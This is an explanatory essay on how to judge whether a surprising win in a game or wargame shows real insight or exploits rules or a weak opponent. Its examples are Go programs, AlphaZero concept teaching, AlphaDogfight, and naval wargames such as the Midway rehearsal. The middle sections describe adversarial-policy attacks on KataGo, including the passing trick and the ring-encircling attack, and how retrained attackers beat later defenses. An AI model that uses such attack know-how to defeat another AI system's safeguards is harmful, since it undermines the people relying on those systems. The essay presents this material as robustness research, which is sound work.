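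Deep search can give more certainty on smaller boards. KataGo's developers publish opening books, which are tables of the best opening moves it can find. The 7×7 books are possibly close to optimal, but the 9×9 books are much less certain. KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* describes an early choice by Black that nearly all strong programs rate as a mistake, but the book still gives Black a 20 to 25 percent chance of winning afterward, down from 45 to 50 percent. An update in February 2026 made the 9×9 books about 70 percent larger and corrected several blind spots. A full board has more than four times as many points as a 9×9 board, so KataGo's favorable evaluation of Move 37 is well informed but doesn't prove that the move is good.

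A further check needs a program that is likely to make different mistakes. KataGo and AlphaGo both combine a neural network with a search through possible moves, so they may misjudge the same kinds of position. When KataGo's author, David Wu, used it to check human solutions to a famous Go problem, he at least avoided giving it the answer. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* explains that KataGo began its training games from positions in earlier solution attempts, but nobody told it which moves people thought best, so if it chose one of those moves, it had not copied the choice from them.

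Historical human games offer another fairly independent comparison. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, over 300 years of Go games, human players' moves increasingly agreed with those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Before 2017 the players couldn't have copied such a program, and AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Two separate learning processes were therefore moving toward the same play, which is good evidence that both were improving. Agreement has risen steeply since 2017, but this is weaker confirmation because players can now look up the program's choice.

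### When professionals adopt a program's ideas

Professional players have a strong reason to reject bad ideas, which lose them games and prize money. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study of 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. According to Scientific American, they judged each move with a superhuman program that simulated 10,000 continuations. They scored each decision by how far the win rate after the player's move fell below the win rate after the program's choice. If the program's move would win 52 percent of the time and the player's 49 percent, the player lost three percentage points.

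The researchers measured a game's novelty by how early in its first 60 moves it departed from every earlier recorded game, so a departure at move 9 scored higher than one at move 15. After superhuman programs arrived, players made better decisions and departed from known play more often. New moves also became more closely associated with good decisions.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as better coaching. But in another study, Shin and colleagues compared Korean Army players, who had no access to the new programs, with peers who did. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has affected elite players, reports that the Army players did not improve significantly, while their peers did. It also describes an analysis in which average decision quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of the release of a free program in early 2017,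 and by two points in less than two years. Karlsson dates the change a little later, to about 18 months after AlphaGo's match, when the open-source program Leela Zero came out. On either date, watching AlphaGo win was apparently not enough, and players improved when they could use a program to analyze their own positions.

A more important limit here is that the 2023 study judged moves using a program of the same general type as the ones players were learning from, so a player who memorized a program's mistake could have received credit for it. "Novel" also means only that a move is new to the record of human games, and the player may have copied it from a computer before the game. The results are averages over millions of decisions, so they don't show whether any particular idea was sound. Win rates don't show this either, because when both players learn the same improvement, one of them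 still loses.

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tracked the standard patterns that players rely on for the first eight moves in each corner, using professional games from 2003 to 2021. Professionals had almost never played the AI era's most popular pattern before the first public release of a strong program in February 2017, but its share rose to 18.7 percent soon afterward. The earlier favorites quickly went out of use. By the program's estimates, the new patterns also left the two players in more equal positions, which is what a standard pattern is supposed to do.

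As the new moves became popular, play became less varied. The four most common patterns made up 8 to 13 percent of the total for about 15 years, then rose to as much as 37 percent. Players who copy the same program are not judging its moves independently. Lee Sedol has compared the practice to copying from an answer key, in an MIT Technology Review article that Laight (2026) quotes on a chess forum. The same article reports that even top players don't understand all of the programs' moves.

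Some evidence suggests that players do more than copy the new patterns. Choi and colleagues found that the best tenth of players took up the patterns more than the weakest tenth did, although anyone can memorize eight moves. They suggest that strong players understand the patterns better and can work out how to continue. Lee made a similar point in a July 2026 lecture reported by the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026), saying that AI has widened the gap between players because those at the top make better use of it. Players also spent less time on the standard patterns and more on the later part of the game. They can't prepare every position there, so how well they play is the better test of whether they have understood an idea.

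### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested understanding more directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The researchers wanted to find ideas in its chess that people didn't already have, and see whether top players could learn them.

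The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other, chose different moves. The knowledge that separates those versions must have come late in training, so it is unlikely to be elementary. For each position, the researchers used AlphaZero's search to generate its preferred line of play and several worse ones.

Inside AlphaZero's neural network, every position produces a long list of numbers, z. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, v, most of them zero. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives v · z, a score for how strongly the concept is present. They looked for weights that satisfied

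v · z(preferred line, step t) ≥ v · z(worse line, step t)

at every step t. For a plan that works by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Other positions that met the same conditions then served as further examples of the concept.

Many of these candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To remove them, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in less than 20 percent of a concept's positions. They trained this version on some of the positions and tested it on others. It improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

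The next filter removed concepts that were not new. The researchers tried to rebuild each v from patterns in the network's response to grandmasters' games, and then from patterns in its response to AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters.

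Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the surviving concepts. Each player had a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They attempted the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

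| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But given these published counts and the net gain of 11 puzzles, the ordinary standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that minimum, but the experiment is small, and the researchers call it a proof of concept.

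The study also lacked a control group of grandmasters who studied ordinary puzzles. The players may have just learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think grandmasters already look for such moves. The study also didn't test whether the grandmasters could win games with AlphaZero's choices, since they only had to predict them. Having them play out the positions against a strong program could test this.

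In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first sent it two squares further, to g5, where a black pawn could attack it by moving to h6, and only then brought it back to e3. The detour weakens the black king's position by drawing the pawn forward, although it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, or nine points of material for six by the usual count. This leaves White better only because the pawn is on h6; otherwise White would be lost. The researchers found this critical step in the plan by changing the position of that one pawn, much as a correction test does in a wargame.

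### What success or failure at teaching shows

Teaching is useful evidence because the student has to succeed in positions that were not in the lesson. Memorizing a solution, or a move that works only because of some accident in one position, doesn't help a player in the next. If studying a few examples improves play elsewhere, the moves in them probably work for the same reason, and the student has learned it.

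A student's failure to learn the idea is much less informative. The student may be too weak or the lesson too short, and the grandmasters received only sample lines, with no explanation in words. An idea may also be right but complicated. Computers have solved chess endings with few pieces exactly, and some of the wins take hundreds of sound moves in which strong players can't see a plan.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people manage to teach 60 percent of general ideas and 10 percent of one-off tricks. An evaluator who starts at even odds that a move reflects a general idea should raise that chance to 86 percent if the teaching succeeds and lower it only to 31 percent if it fails. If the teaching is poor, a failure should change the estimate even less.

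### Why these checks can't show that a wargame is right

A general idea may still be a rule exploit if the game represents something outside itself. Lenat could have taught anyone to withdraw for repairs behind a lifeboat, and the tactic would have worked in match after match. A perfect player would have been right to approve of it under the 1981 rules and to reject it in 1982, when the organizers banned repairs, but a navy could not have learned anything from either judgment about repairing ships under fire.

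Even in Go, a judgment about a move applies only under a particular set of rules. KataGo's analysis of the 7×7 board includes a line for White that is clearly better under Japanese scoring, which distinguishes more finely between results, but only equal otherwise. Go players can accept this because they choose a scoring system before they start, but a navy has no such choice about how far a missile flies.

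Deeper search may even make matters worse in a wargame, since it is more likely to find any serious error in the rules. Many wargames also have no exact value for the program to find. Dean points out that Go has deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, for winning or losing. A program can handle dice fairly easily by averaging over the rolls, but hidden information is harder. If an umpire rules on each move as it comes up, the program has no fixed rules to search.

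A stronger program can also reject a move that would work in reality. If the Liverpool unit's game had let escorts see much farther at night than they really could, a night attack on the surface would have looked unsound no matter how many moves ahead anyone searched, but U-boats would have kept sinking ships that way.

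## Testing whether the win depends on one opponent's weakness

A move that would fail against best play can still beat a particular person or program. After a surprising win, the evaluator needs to know whether other opponents would also have lost, and whether the same opponent would lose again. An informed rematch can answer both questions. The loser learns what happened, practices against the winning strategy, and then plays against it again.

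### Best responses and exploitability

The best response to a strategy is whatever scores highest against it. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, if a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25. Always playing rock would average 0 and always playing scissors −0.25, so paper is the best response.

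Optimal play in this game is to choose all three equally often, which averages 0 against everyone. The player who favors rock averages −0.25 against the best response, so that strategy has an exploitability of 0.25. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss,

exploitability of a strategy = V − its average score against the best response to it

where V is the average score under best play by both sides.

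Always playing paper beats the rock player but loses every game to scissors, so its exploitability is 1. The equal mix has an exploitability of 0, but it gains nothing when an opponent favors rock. A single win is therefore direct evidence only that a strategy beats that particular opponent, not that it is hard to beat.

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in a game as large as Go. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) estimates it by training a program to beat one fixed strategy, and this method produced a program that exploited even a version of AlphaZero. The program's win rate sets only a minimum for how exploitable the strategy is, so a strategy it fails to beat might still lose to a better attacker.

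### How to run an informed rematch

An evaluator could run the test like this:

1. Keep the winning strategy exactly as it was.
2. Give the losing side the full record of the game, including the winner's plan and anything that was hidden during play.
3. Let the loser practice against the strategy for about as long as a real enemy would have to prepare.
4. Play several more games. In some of them, the winning side should use an ordinary strategy, to show how much the practice improved the loser's play in general.
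5. Repeat the games with new opponents, and brief only half of them.
6. Let the winning side revise its strategy too, and play again.

If new opponents beat the strategy without a briefing, the first loser was probably weak or unlucky. If only the briefed opponents beat it, the strategy relied on surprise. A strategy that beats everyone may be sound, or it may exploit the rules. Eurisko's lifeboat would have beaten a fully briefed opponent because the flaw was in the repair rule. A rematch against briefed opponents therefore can't replace the correction and variation tests.

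The conditions must also stay the same. Blue fended off Red's later attacks in Millennium Challenge 2002, but only after the control group had changed the rules.

Shin Jin-seo's handicap match against KataGo in July 2026 shows how hard it is to get a clear result from an ordinary series of games. He lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move, according to the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times. The Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (2026) reports that for the second game he chose a long standard sequence that used up space early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points. Now Finance (2026) reports that KataGo then opened the third game differently, and Shin won it by 11.5 points.

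Shin clearly adapted, but he may have done it by avoiding the kind of position that had beaten him. The match doesn't show whether he had an answer to the move itself. To find out, an evaluator would have to start several games from the position just before the move.

### Lee Sedol's Move 78

Lee had lost the first three games of his 2016 match with AlphaGo and was behind in the fourth. At move 78 he wedged a white stone between black stones in the center. The move impressed the commentators. *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (WGBH, 2016) reports a tweet in which Hassabis acknowledged that AlphaGo's reply was a mistake. Lee won the game.

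Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional, reviewed the game and concluded within a day that the wedge "didn't actually work" (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero* (2018), a forum discussion, cites Kim Myungwan, another top-ranked professional, as saying that the wedge fails if Black answers directly below it. AlphaGo had played one point to the left of that. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo, given the same position, keeps a comfortable lead.

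If this analysis is right, Lee's position was already lost against best play, so every legal move had the same exact value of −1. The wedge was then as sound as any other move, but the right reply to it was harder to find. A player who is losing should choose the move most likely to draw a mistake, and which move that is depends on the opponent.

AlphaGo may not have been the only program with this weakness. A participant in the 2018 discussion believed that Leela Zero, an independent program, also missed the correct reply. AlphaGo's developers tried the position again. In the forum post *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, wineandgolover, who wasn't at the talk, reported that team member Aja Huang said in a June 2016 talk that AlphaGo now found the right answer. But AlphaGo had probably become stronger overall by then, so the correct reply doesn't show that it would have handled other wedges well.

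Go players disagree about whether Lee was aiming at a weakness. One participant in the 2018 discussion suggests he had developed a sense of how AlphaGo played and expected a bad response. Another, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, thinks he simply played the best move he could find. Either way, he won because AlphaGo made a mistake, and a correct reply would have kept Black ahead.

### An attack that ended the game early

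In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched systematically for KataGo's weaknesses by training an attacking program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. Unlike a program in self-play, the attacker improved only by beating KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started with older, easier versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

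The first successful attack took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker secured one corner, left a few weak stones in the large area KataGo controlled, and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. The match used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system for computer Go. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones, so most of KataGo's territory did not count. Human players would have agreed that the weak stones were dead and removed them before counting.

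The attack won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. At that setting, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and it won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, it estimated on average that it was winning by about 134 points, but the attacker's next pass would make it lose by about 86. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the attack depended on these passes by changing KataGo's code so that it could not pass while the outcome was still open. The attacker then lost all 1,600 test games.

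Many Go players did not accept the original result as a fair win. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* (2022), a discussion on a Go server's forum, one player argued that the researchers had only beaten "the server, or the ruleset". Some critics thought KataGo was passing out of politeness, as a person would in a game that was obviously won. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off the features that make KataGo play this way, and that it lost under rules it had trained on and was set to use.

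In the LessWrong discussion, also called *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, one of the researchers argued that KataGo's network had failed at something its training should have taught it. A critic answered that such positions may have been too rare in training for the network to learn them, and that KataGo could detect the danger with a modest amount of search. On this view, the developers had little reason to spend training time on these positions.

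Both sides have a point, because the win had two causes. The computer scoring rules stand in for the way people settle a finished game, and the attack was a rule exploit because it worked only where the two differ. It also needed an opponent that did not look far enough ahead to see what passing would do. An informed player could have refused to pass and captured the stray stones. A moderator in the server discussion recalled that, some years earlier, a cheater had used a similar trick on several accounts to beat a bot, and that the server had to shut down the affected bots until someone fixed them.

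### An attack on encircling groups

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks dead and leads KataGo to surround it with a ring. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe and usually estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 percent, often until one move before the attacker captures the ring.

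This attack does not depend on how the game ends or on unusual scoring. It also works when KataGo searches far more deeply than it needs to beat any human. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

| Opponent | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| KataGo without search | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| KataGo, 4,096 visits | 973 of 1,000 |
| KataGo, 1 million visits | 41 of 50 |
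| KataGo, 10 million visits | 36 of 50 |
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker's few wins against the last two programs are notable because it had never trained against them and even the best human players almost never beat them.

The attacker is nevertheless poor at Go. It lost to a novice on the research team and earned a beginner's ranking over more than 2,300 public games. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would easily beat it, a circular pattern like that of rock-paper-scissors. Someone who saw only its record against KataGo would have thought it was the strongest player in the world.

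Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. *Human games*, the researchers' collection of these games, also records that he won six of nine against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

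The attack would therefore pass the teaching test used for AlphaZero's chess ideas. But it works only against a family of programs, and people easily see the danger to the ring. An evaluator should check both whether the student can use the idea in new positions and which opponents the student can beat with it.

The attack also matters to evaluators who use KataGo to check moves. If an unknown player had won by capturing a ring, KataGo would have rated the winner's position as nearly hopeless until just before the capture. In five positions where KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, the researchers gave it 1 billion, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

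### When the defender learns and the attacker learns again

KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. By the following May, the original attacker had lost all 50 games in one test against the updated program at just 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated program, the attacker won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring. An evaluator who tested only the original attacker would have wrongly concluded that KataGo could handle the attack once it had trained on rings.

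Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses in more depth. The first was KataGo's continued training on known attack positions. In the second, an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The third replaced the program's convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small areas of the board, with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points more directly.

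All three defenses coped well with old attacks, but new or retrained attackers beat them.

| Defended program | Visits | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These attacks all used rings. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but worked less well against deeper search.

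The defenses did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. A later program in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two network designs and cut the ring attack's average success rate from about 70 to 24 percent. The paper leaves the design of other attacks to future research, so an attacker trained specifically to beat the new program could succeed more often.

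Human players find the different rings much alike and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn them almost one at a time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that none of them creates.

This is why the informed rematch needs its last step, in which both sides can adapt, to show whether the underlying weakness is still there. Holding the winning strategy fixed shows only whether the loser can beat that exact strategy. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested six defenses for trained agents against 432 attackers. The strongest attackers against one defense were mostly not the strongest against another, so a fixed set of attackers can make a new defense look safer than it is.

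### AlphaDogfight

On August 20, 2020, a program from the defense contractor Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, held at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The pilot, whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, Banger, never fired a shot. Heron had trained its program by reinforcement learning on 4 billion simulated fights, according to *AI Versus Ace*.

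The program often flew almost straight at its opponent and attacked as the two aircraft closed. Two jets flying toward each other at 500 miles an hour each close a 3,000-foot gap in about two seconds, so an attacker has very little time to aim. Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* reports that pilots watching the contest pointed out that such passes would break the rules for training flights. Those rules require a safety "bubble" around each aircraft, but the simulation did not.

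Aviation Week describes several other ways in which the simulation suited the program. The program received exact information about both aircraft, while Banger had to rely on a virtual-reality headset. The gun was a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, and an aircraft did damage by keeping the cone on its target. The cone is about 52 feet across at its far end, roughly the length of an F-16. If the program's information had been a tenth of a second late, a jet crossing its path at 500 miles an hour would have moved 73 feet, enough to leave a cone aimed at its old position. The program could have learned to predict that movement, but it didn't have to in the trials.

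Banger got a limited form of informed rematch, because he had watched the program's earlier fights and the contest rules did not allow it to learn during the tournament. He used evasive maneuvers to avoid a quick defeat, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. In the fifth fight he turned away hard to gain distance, but this only delayed his defeat. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) describes him diving to 13,000 feet to draw the program toward the ground. The program couldn't aim its gun at him for a few seconds, but then got behind him again.

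The program's win therefore did not depend entirely on surprise. But five fights are too few to show that the pilot had no way to counter it. A pilot with a 45 percent chance in each fight would still lose five in a row about one time in twenty. A better test would have given several pilots a few weeks in the simulator with the program.

More practice would not have removed the program's perfect information or the simplified gun. An evaluator could measure their effect by adding delays and errors to the program's data, replacing the cone with simulated bullets and playing again. Real enemies don't observe the safety bubble either, so the head-on attack may have exposed a habit that pilots acquire from peacetime rules. If the attack also works with realistic sensors and guns, and the attacker can avoid a collision, it is a strategic insight about how pilots should train.

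### AI-controlled jets in the air

DARPA next moved the work to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly while human pilots sit on board. AI programs first controlled it in December 2022. In September 2023, one of them flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA and the Air Force announced this in April 2024. They said the aircraft had come within 2,000 feet of each other in nose-to-nose passes, and that the pilots on board the X-62A had never needed to switch the program off.

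These flights tested whether a program could handle a real aircraft and keep to the safety rules while it fought a human pilot. The developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight software over 21 flights, which suggests that moving from simulator to aircraft took a lot of work. But the flights differed from the 2020 contest. Nobody fired a gun, and the safety rules excluded the most dangerous head-on attacks. The Air Force also declined to say who had won, so the announcement gave outsiders no score to compare with the earlier 5–0.

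In 2025 the aircraft maker Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI program called Centaur fly a Gripen E fighter, in one flight against another Gripen. The program maneuvered the aircraft and signaled when the pilot should fire. These engagements were long-range, so they provide almost no evidence about close-range gun attacks.

Pilots could test the disputed tactic in real jets by fighting simulated opponents projected into their headsets, so a head-on pass would carry no risk of collision. They would feel the physical strain that Banger did not feel in the simulator, but the opponents' sensors and guns would still be only as realistic as the software.

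### When the weak opponent is the real one

A strategy that works against only one opponent can still be valuable if that's the one you face. Commanders don't fight perfect opponents, and a plan that is safe against every response may fail to exploit a real mistake. Lee needed to beat the version of AlphaGo he was playing, and Move 78 did that whether or not a later program could refute it.

The main risk is that the opponent has already learned. Against the player who favors rock, always playing paper gains 0.25 per game, but it loses 1 per game if that player has caught on and switched to scissors. Playing all three moves equally often breaks even in both cases. Paper is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the opponent still favors rock is above 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80 percent. If a successful surprise were worth 4 points instead of 0.25, the threshold would fall to 20 percent.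 A trick that will work only once may therefore be worth using if that one success could decide a campaign.

The opponent in the game must also resemble the real one. A US officer playing an enemy commander brings a US officer's habits, and a plan that exploits them may fail against the actual enemy. Admiral Horton, a former submariner, was a closer match when he played a U-boat commander in Liverpool, but German captains in 1942 had more recent experience and could learn from each night's attack.

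The resemblance is much less of a problem when the loser is on the evaluator's own side. Banger was an Air Force pilot, and other pilots trained under the same rules probably share some of his habits. The Air Force could use his defeat to look for weaknesses in its training even if the program's strategy would lose to a better opponent. It would then need to test the new training against a program that can also adapt, since KataGo's developers found it easier to beat the old attacker than one that had adapted.

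## What judges and players' own explanations add

Organizers usually run a wargame once, and few have the money for rematches or a second simulator. The evaluator then depends on what people say about the win. Umpires can say whether the winning move looked realistic, and the winner can explain why it worked.

### What umpires notice and miss

A person may notice that a results table is wrong, while software uses whatever table it has. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) gives the example of an umpire who looks up a battle in the wrong weapons table, an artifact that taints every decision the players then base on the result. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, also describes a display fault that shows a Red unit far from its true position. He objects to excusing such a fault as the fog of war unless the designers meant the game to include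 such failures.

An umpire can also recognize luck. In a board game designed by students at the college, a small Red force wrecked a larger Blue fleet by rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row. A Blue player complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" The chance of this on any given five rolls is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, and Rubel argues that the real factors the die stood for would line up even more rarely. But streaks are more likely in long games, and about one in twenty games with 200 such rolls will contain one.

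Even heavily computerized games need umpires. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk (2026) describe Global 21, the largest game in the Naval War College's history, with more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days. New simulation tools helped determine which ships each side could find and track. They write that as games use more such models, staff have to check the output, resolve unexpected results and put them in a form players can use. The college also tried AI tools for analysis and compared their findings with those of human analysts. Compton and colleagues warn that these tools can struggle to identify which player decisions mattered, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on them alone to find the critical step.

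Rubel says umpires also rarely identify cases where a win depends partly on the opponent's carelessness. Players take more risks than real commanders because nobody will die and the game ends after the last move. In the Cold War games he describes, Blue players often lost amphibious groups they had left in exposed positions. Red's success in such a game depends partly on mistakes a real admiral might not make.

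### Why experts reject surprises

An expert's sense of what is realistic comes from experience, so it is least reliable when a situation is new. Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that the usual methods of ruling on results fail for problems where there is little experience or data, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict. One of the main causes he gives is the false assumption that umpires are impartial. Even commentators who knew Go far better than any umpire can know a future war first took Move 37 for a misclick.

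Suppose, with invented figures, that umpires in familiar situations call 90 percent of exploits unrealistic but only 10 percent of insights. In the earlier naval example, a verdict of "unrealistic" would cut the chance of insight from 42 percent to about 8 percent. In unfamiliar situations, umpires might still reject 90 percent of exploits but also 60 percent of insights, because nearly everything new looks strange to them. The same verdict would then lower the chance only to 33 percent.

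Institutions can also ignore a result without anyone overruling it. Rubel (2019), in *The Medium Is the Message*, says the Naval War College's games between the world wars let officers air new ideas without fear of embarrassment. Those games repeatedly showed that the Navy would need bases in the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands before it could relieve the Philippines, but supporters of a direct thrust across the Pacific prevailed until the mid-1930s.

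Sponsors have a stake in a game's result and can be too quick to accept one they like. The college's Global War Game of 2000 examined whether computer networks would let commanders decide faster. The control group played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, made quick and aggressive decisions. This let Blue's commanders strike first, and they won decisively. The report on the game praised networked speed. Rubel, who was there, thought the leadership's behavior so unrealistic that it invalidated the conclusion. He adds that contractors who hope for more work have a reason to tell sponsors what they want to hear. *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) examines how people can use games to deceive decision-makers and how decision-makers use them to deceive themselves.

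Umpires can bias a game even when every ruling they make is correct. Suppose a game of 100 engagements contains ten errors, five favoring each side. If the umpires investigate only the results that surprise them, and Red's successes surprise them more, they may fix the five errors that helped Red and leave the five that helped Blue. Each correction makes one engagement more accurate, but the game as a whole now favors Blue. The control group in 2002 did something similar when it cut Red's hits on the fleet but let Blue keep the benefit of interceptors it would not have had.

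### The Japanese game before Midway

In the spring of 1942, the staff of Japan's Combined Fleet rehearsed its plan to attack Midway Atoll and draw out the American carriers. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) recounts how the officer playing the Americans sent land-based bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and got nine hits, enough to sink the Akagi and the Kaga. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff, found this ludicrous. Mitsuo Fuchida, a naval aviator whose 1955 book is Rubel's source, wrote that Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved the Akagi, and that the Kaga also returned to the game later. On June 4 the Americans fatally damaged both ships and Japan's two other carriers off Midway.

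The usual lesson is that the umpires flattered their superiors and the fleet suffered for it. A 2002 U.S. Naval Institute column drew this lesson while discussing Millennium Challenge, saying that the umpires "did not want to offend their betters". *H-006-1*, an official US Navy history from Naval History and Heritage Command, says that the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did. The umpire ruled his actions "impossible", and the Japanese got their lost ships back.

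Rubel disagrees about the bombing and calls the umpires "perfectly justified". The aircraft bombed from level flight instead of diving at their targets, and level bombers had generally done badly against ships. A bomb dropped from 15,000 feet takes about half a minute to fall, during which a carrier making 30 knots covers some 1,500 feet, nearly twice its own length, and can turn. In the real battle, the level bombers from Midway hit none of the carriers, and dive-bombers from the American carriers did the fatal damage. The dice result therefore matched the battle in which two carriers were hit, but attributed the hits to a type of attack that had failed.

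Whether the roll was unusual depends on how the umpire read the dice. If he took the total of two ordinary dice as the number of hits, nine or more would come up 28 percent of the time, and the average attack would score seven hits. In that case the roll was unremarkable, and the rule made level bombers far too effective. Ugaki should then have changed the rule for every such attack by either side, because overruling one result left it in place. Fuchida also wrote that the umpires altered the results of air combat, always in Japan's favor.

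The more important warning came at another point in the game, when someone asked what would happen if an American carrier force ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were raiding Midway. According to Rubel, the planners seem to have ignored the question because their plan depended on surprise and they had no time to make another. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countdown to Midway 27 May 1942* (2009) adds that the final round of games, which ended on May 25, exposed a gap in the planned air searches. The American carriers were waiting northeast of Midway when the Japanese arrived.

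Canceling the nine hits did not make the ambush less likely, because the ambush depended on where the Americans were and whether Japanese scouts would find them. After reversing a result, an umpire should therefore check which other parts of the chain of events are still plausible. Rubel says the game should at least have led the planners to search that sector more widely, but they did not.

The game was probably less prophetic than the legend suggests. The museum quotes Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, historians of the battle, who called it "four days of scripted silliness". Accounts differ on whether the American side carried out the ambush in the game or someone only asked about it. But the fleet could have acted on the question without trusting the game's results.

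### A procedure for rulings

The Midway game suggests some precautions for an umpire who has to rule on a surprising win.

1. **State objections before seeing who gains.** Before play starts, umpires write down the results they would refuse to accept, such as more than two hits by level bombers on a moving ship. If a dispute comes up later, a colleague describes the event to them without naming the sides. Experts will sometimes guess, but they will have to explain any departure from what they wrote.
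2. **Name the physical step that would fail.** "Unrealistic" gives nobody anything to check. An objection that the carrier would have turned before the bombs landed can be compared with the results of real attacks. Nobody could have made a similar objection to the ambush, since American carriers could plainly sail to a point northeast of Midway.
3. **Apply the same standard to both sides.** Whenever the umpires overturn a Red result, they review a comparable Blue one. They also check a random sample of results that surprised nobody.
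4. **Keep the concept's sponsor out of the ruling.** A sponsor may need to restart a game or restore lost ships so that play can continue. The control group should record this as a decision about the schedule, not as a ruling on the battle.

For the last of these, Rubel recommends that a disinterested organization run the game, or at least analyze it, and that its staff be protected from being fired over uncomfortable results. The head of the sponsoring organization should also hear the results directly, before subordinates can soften them.

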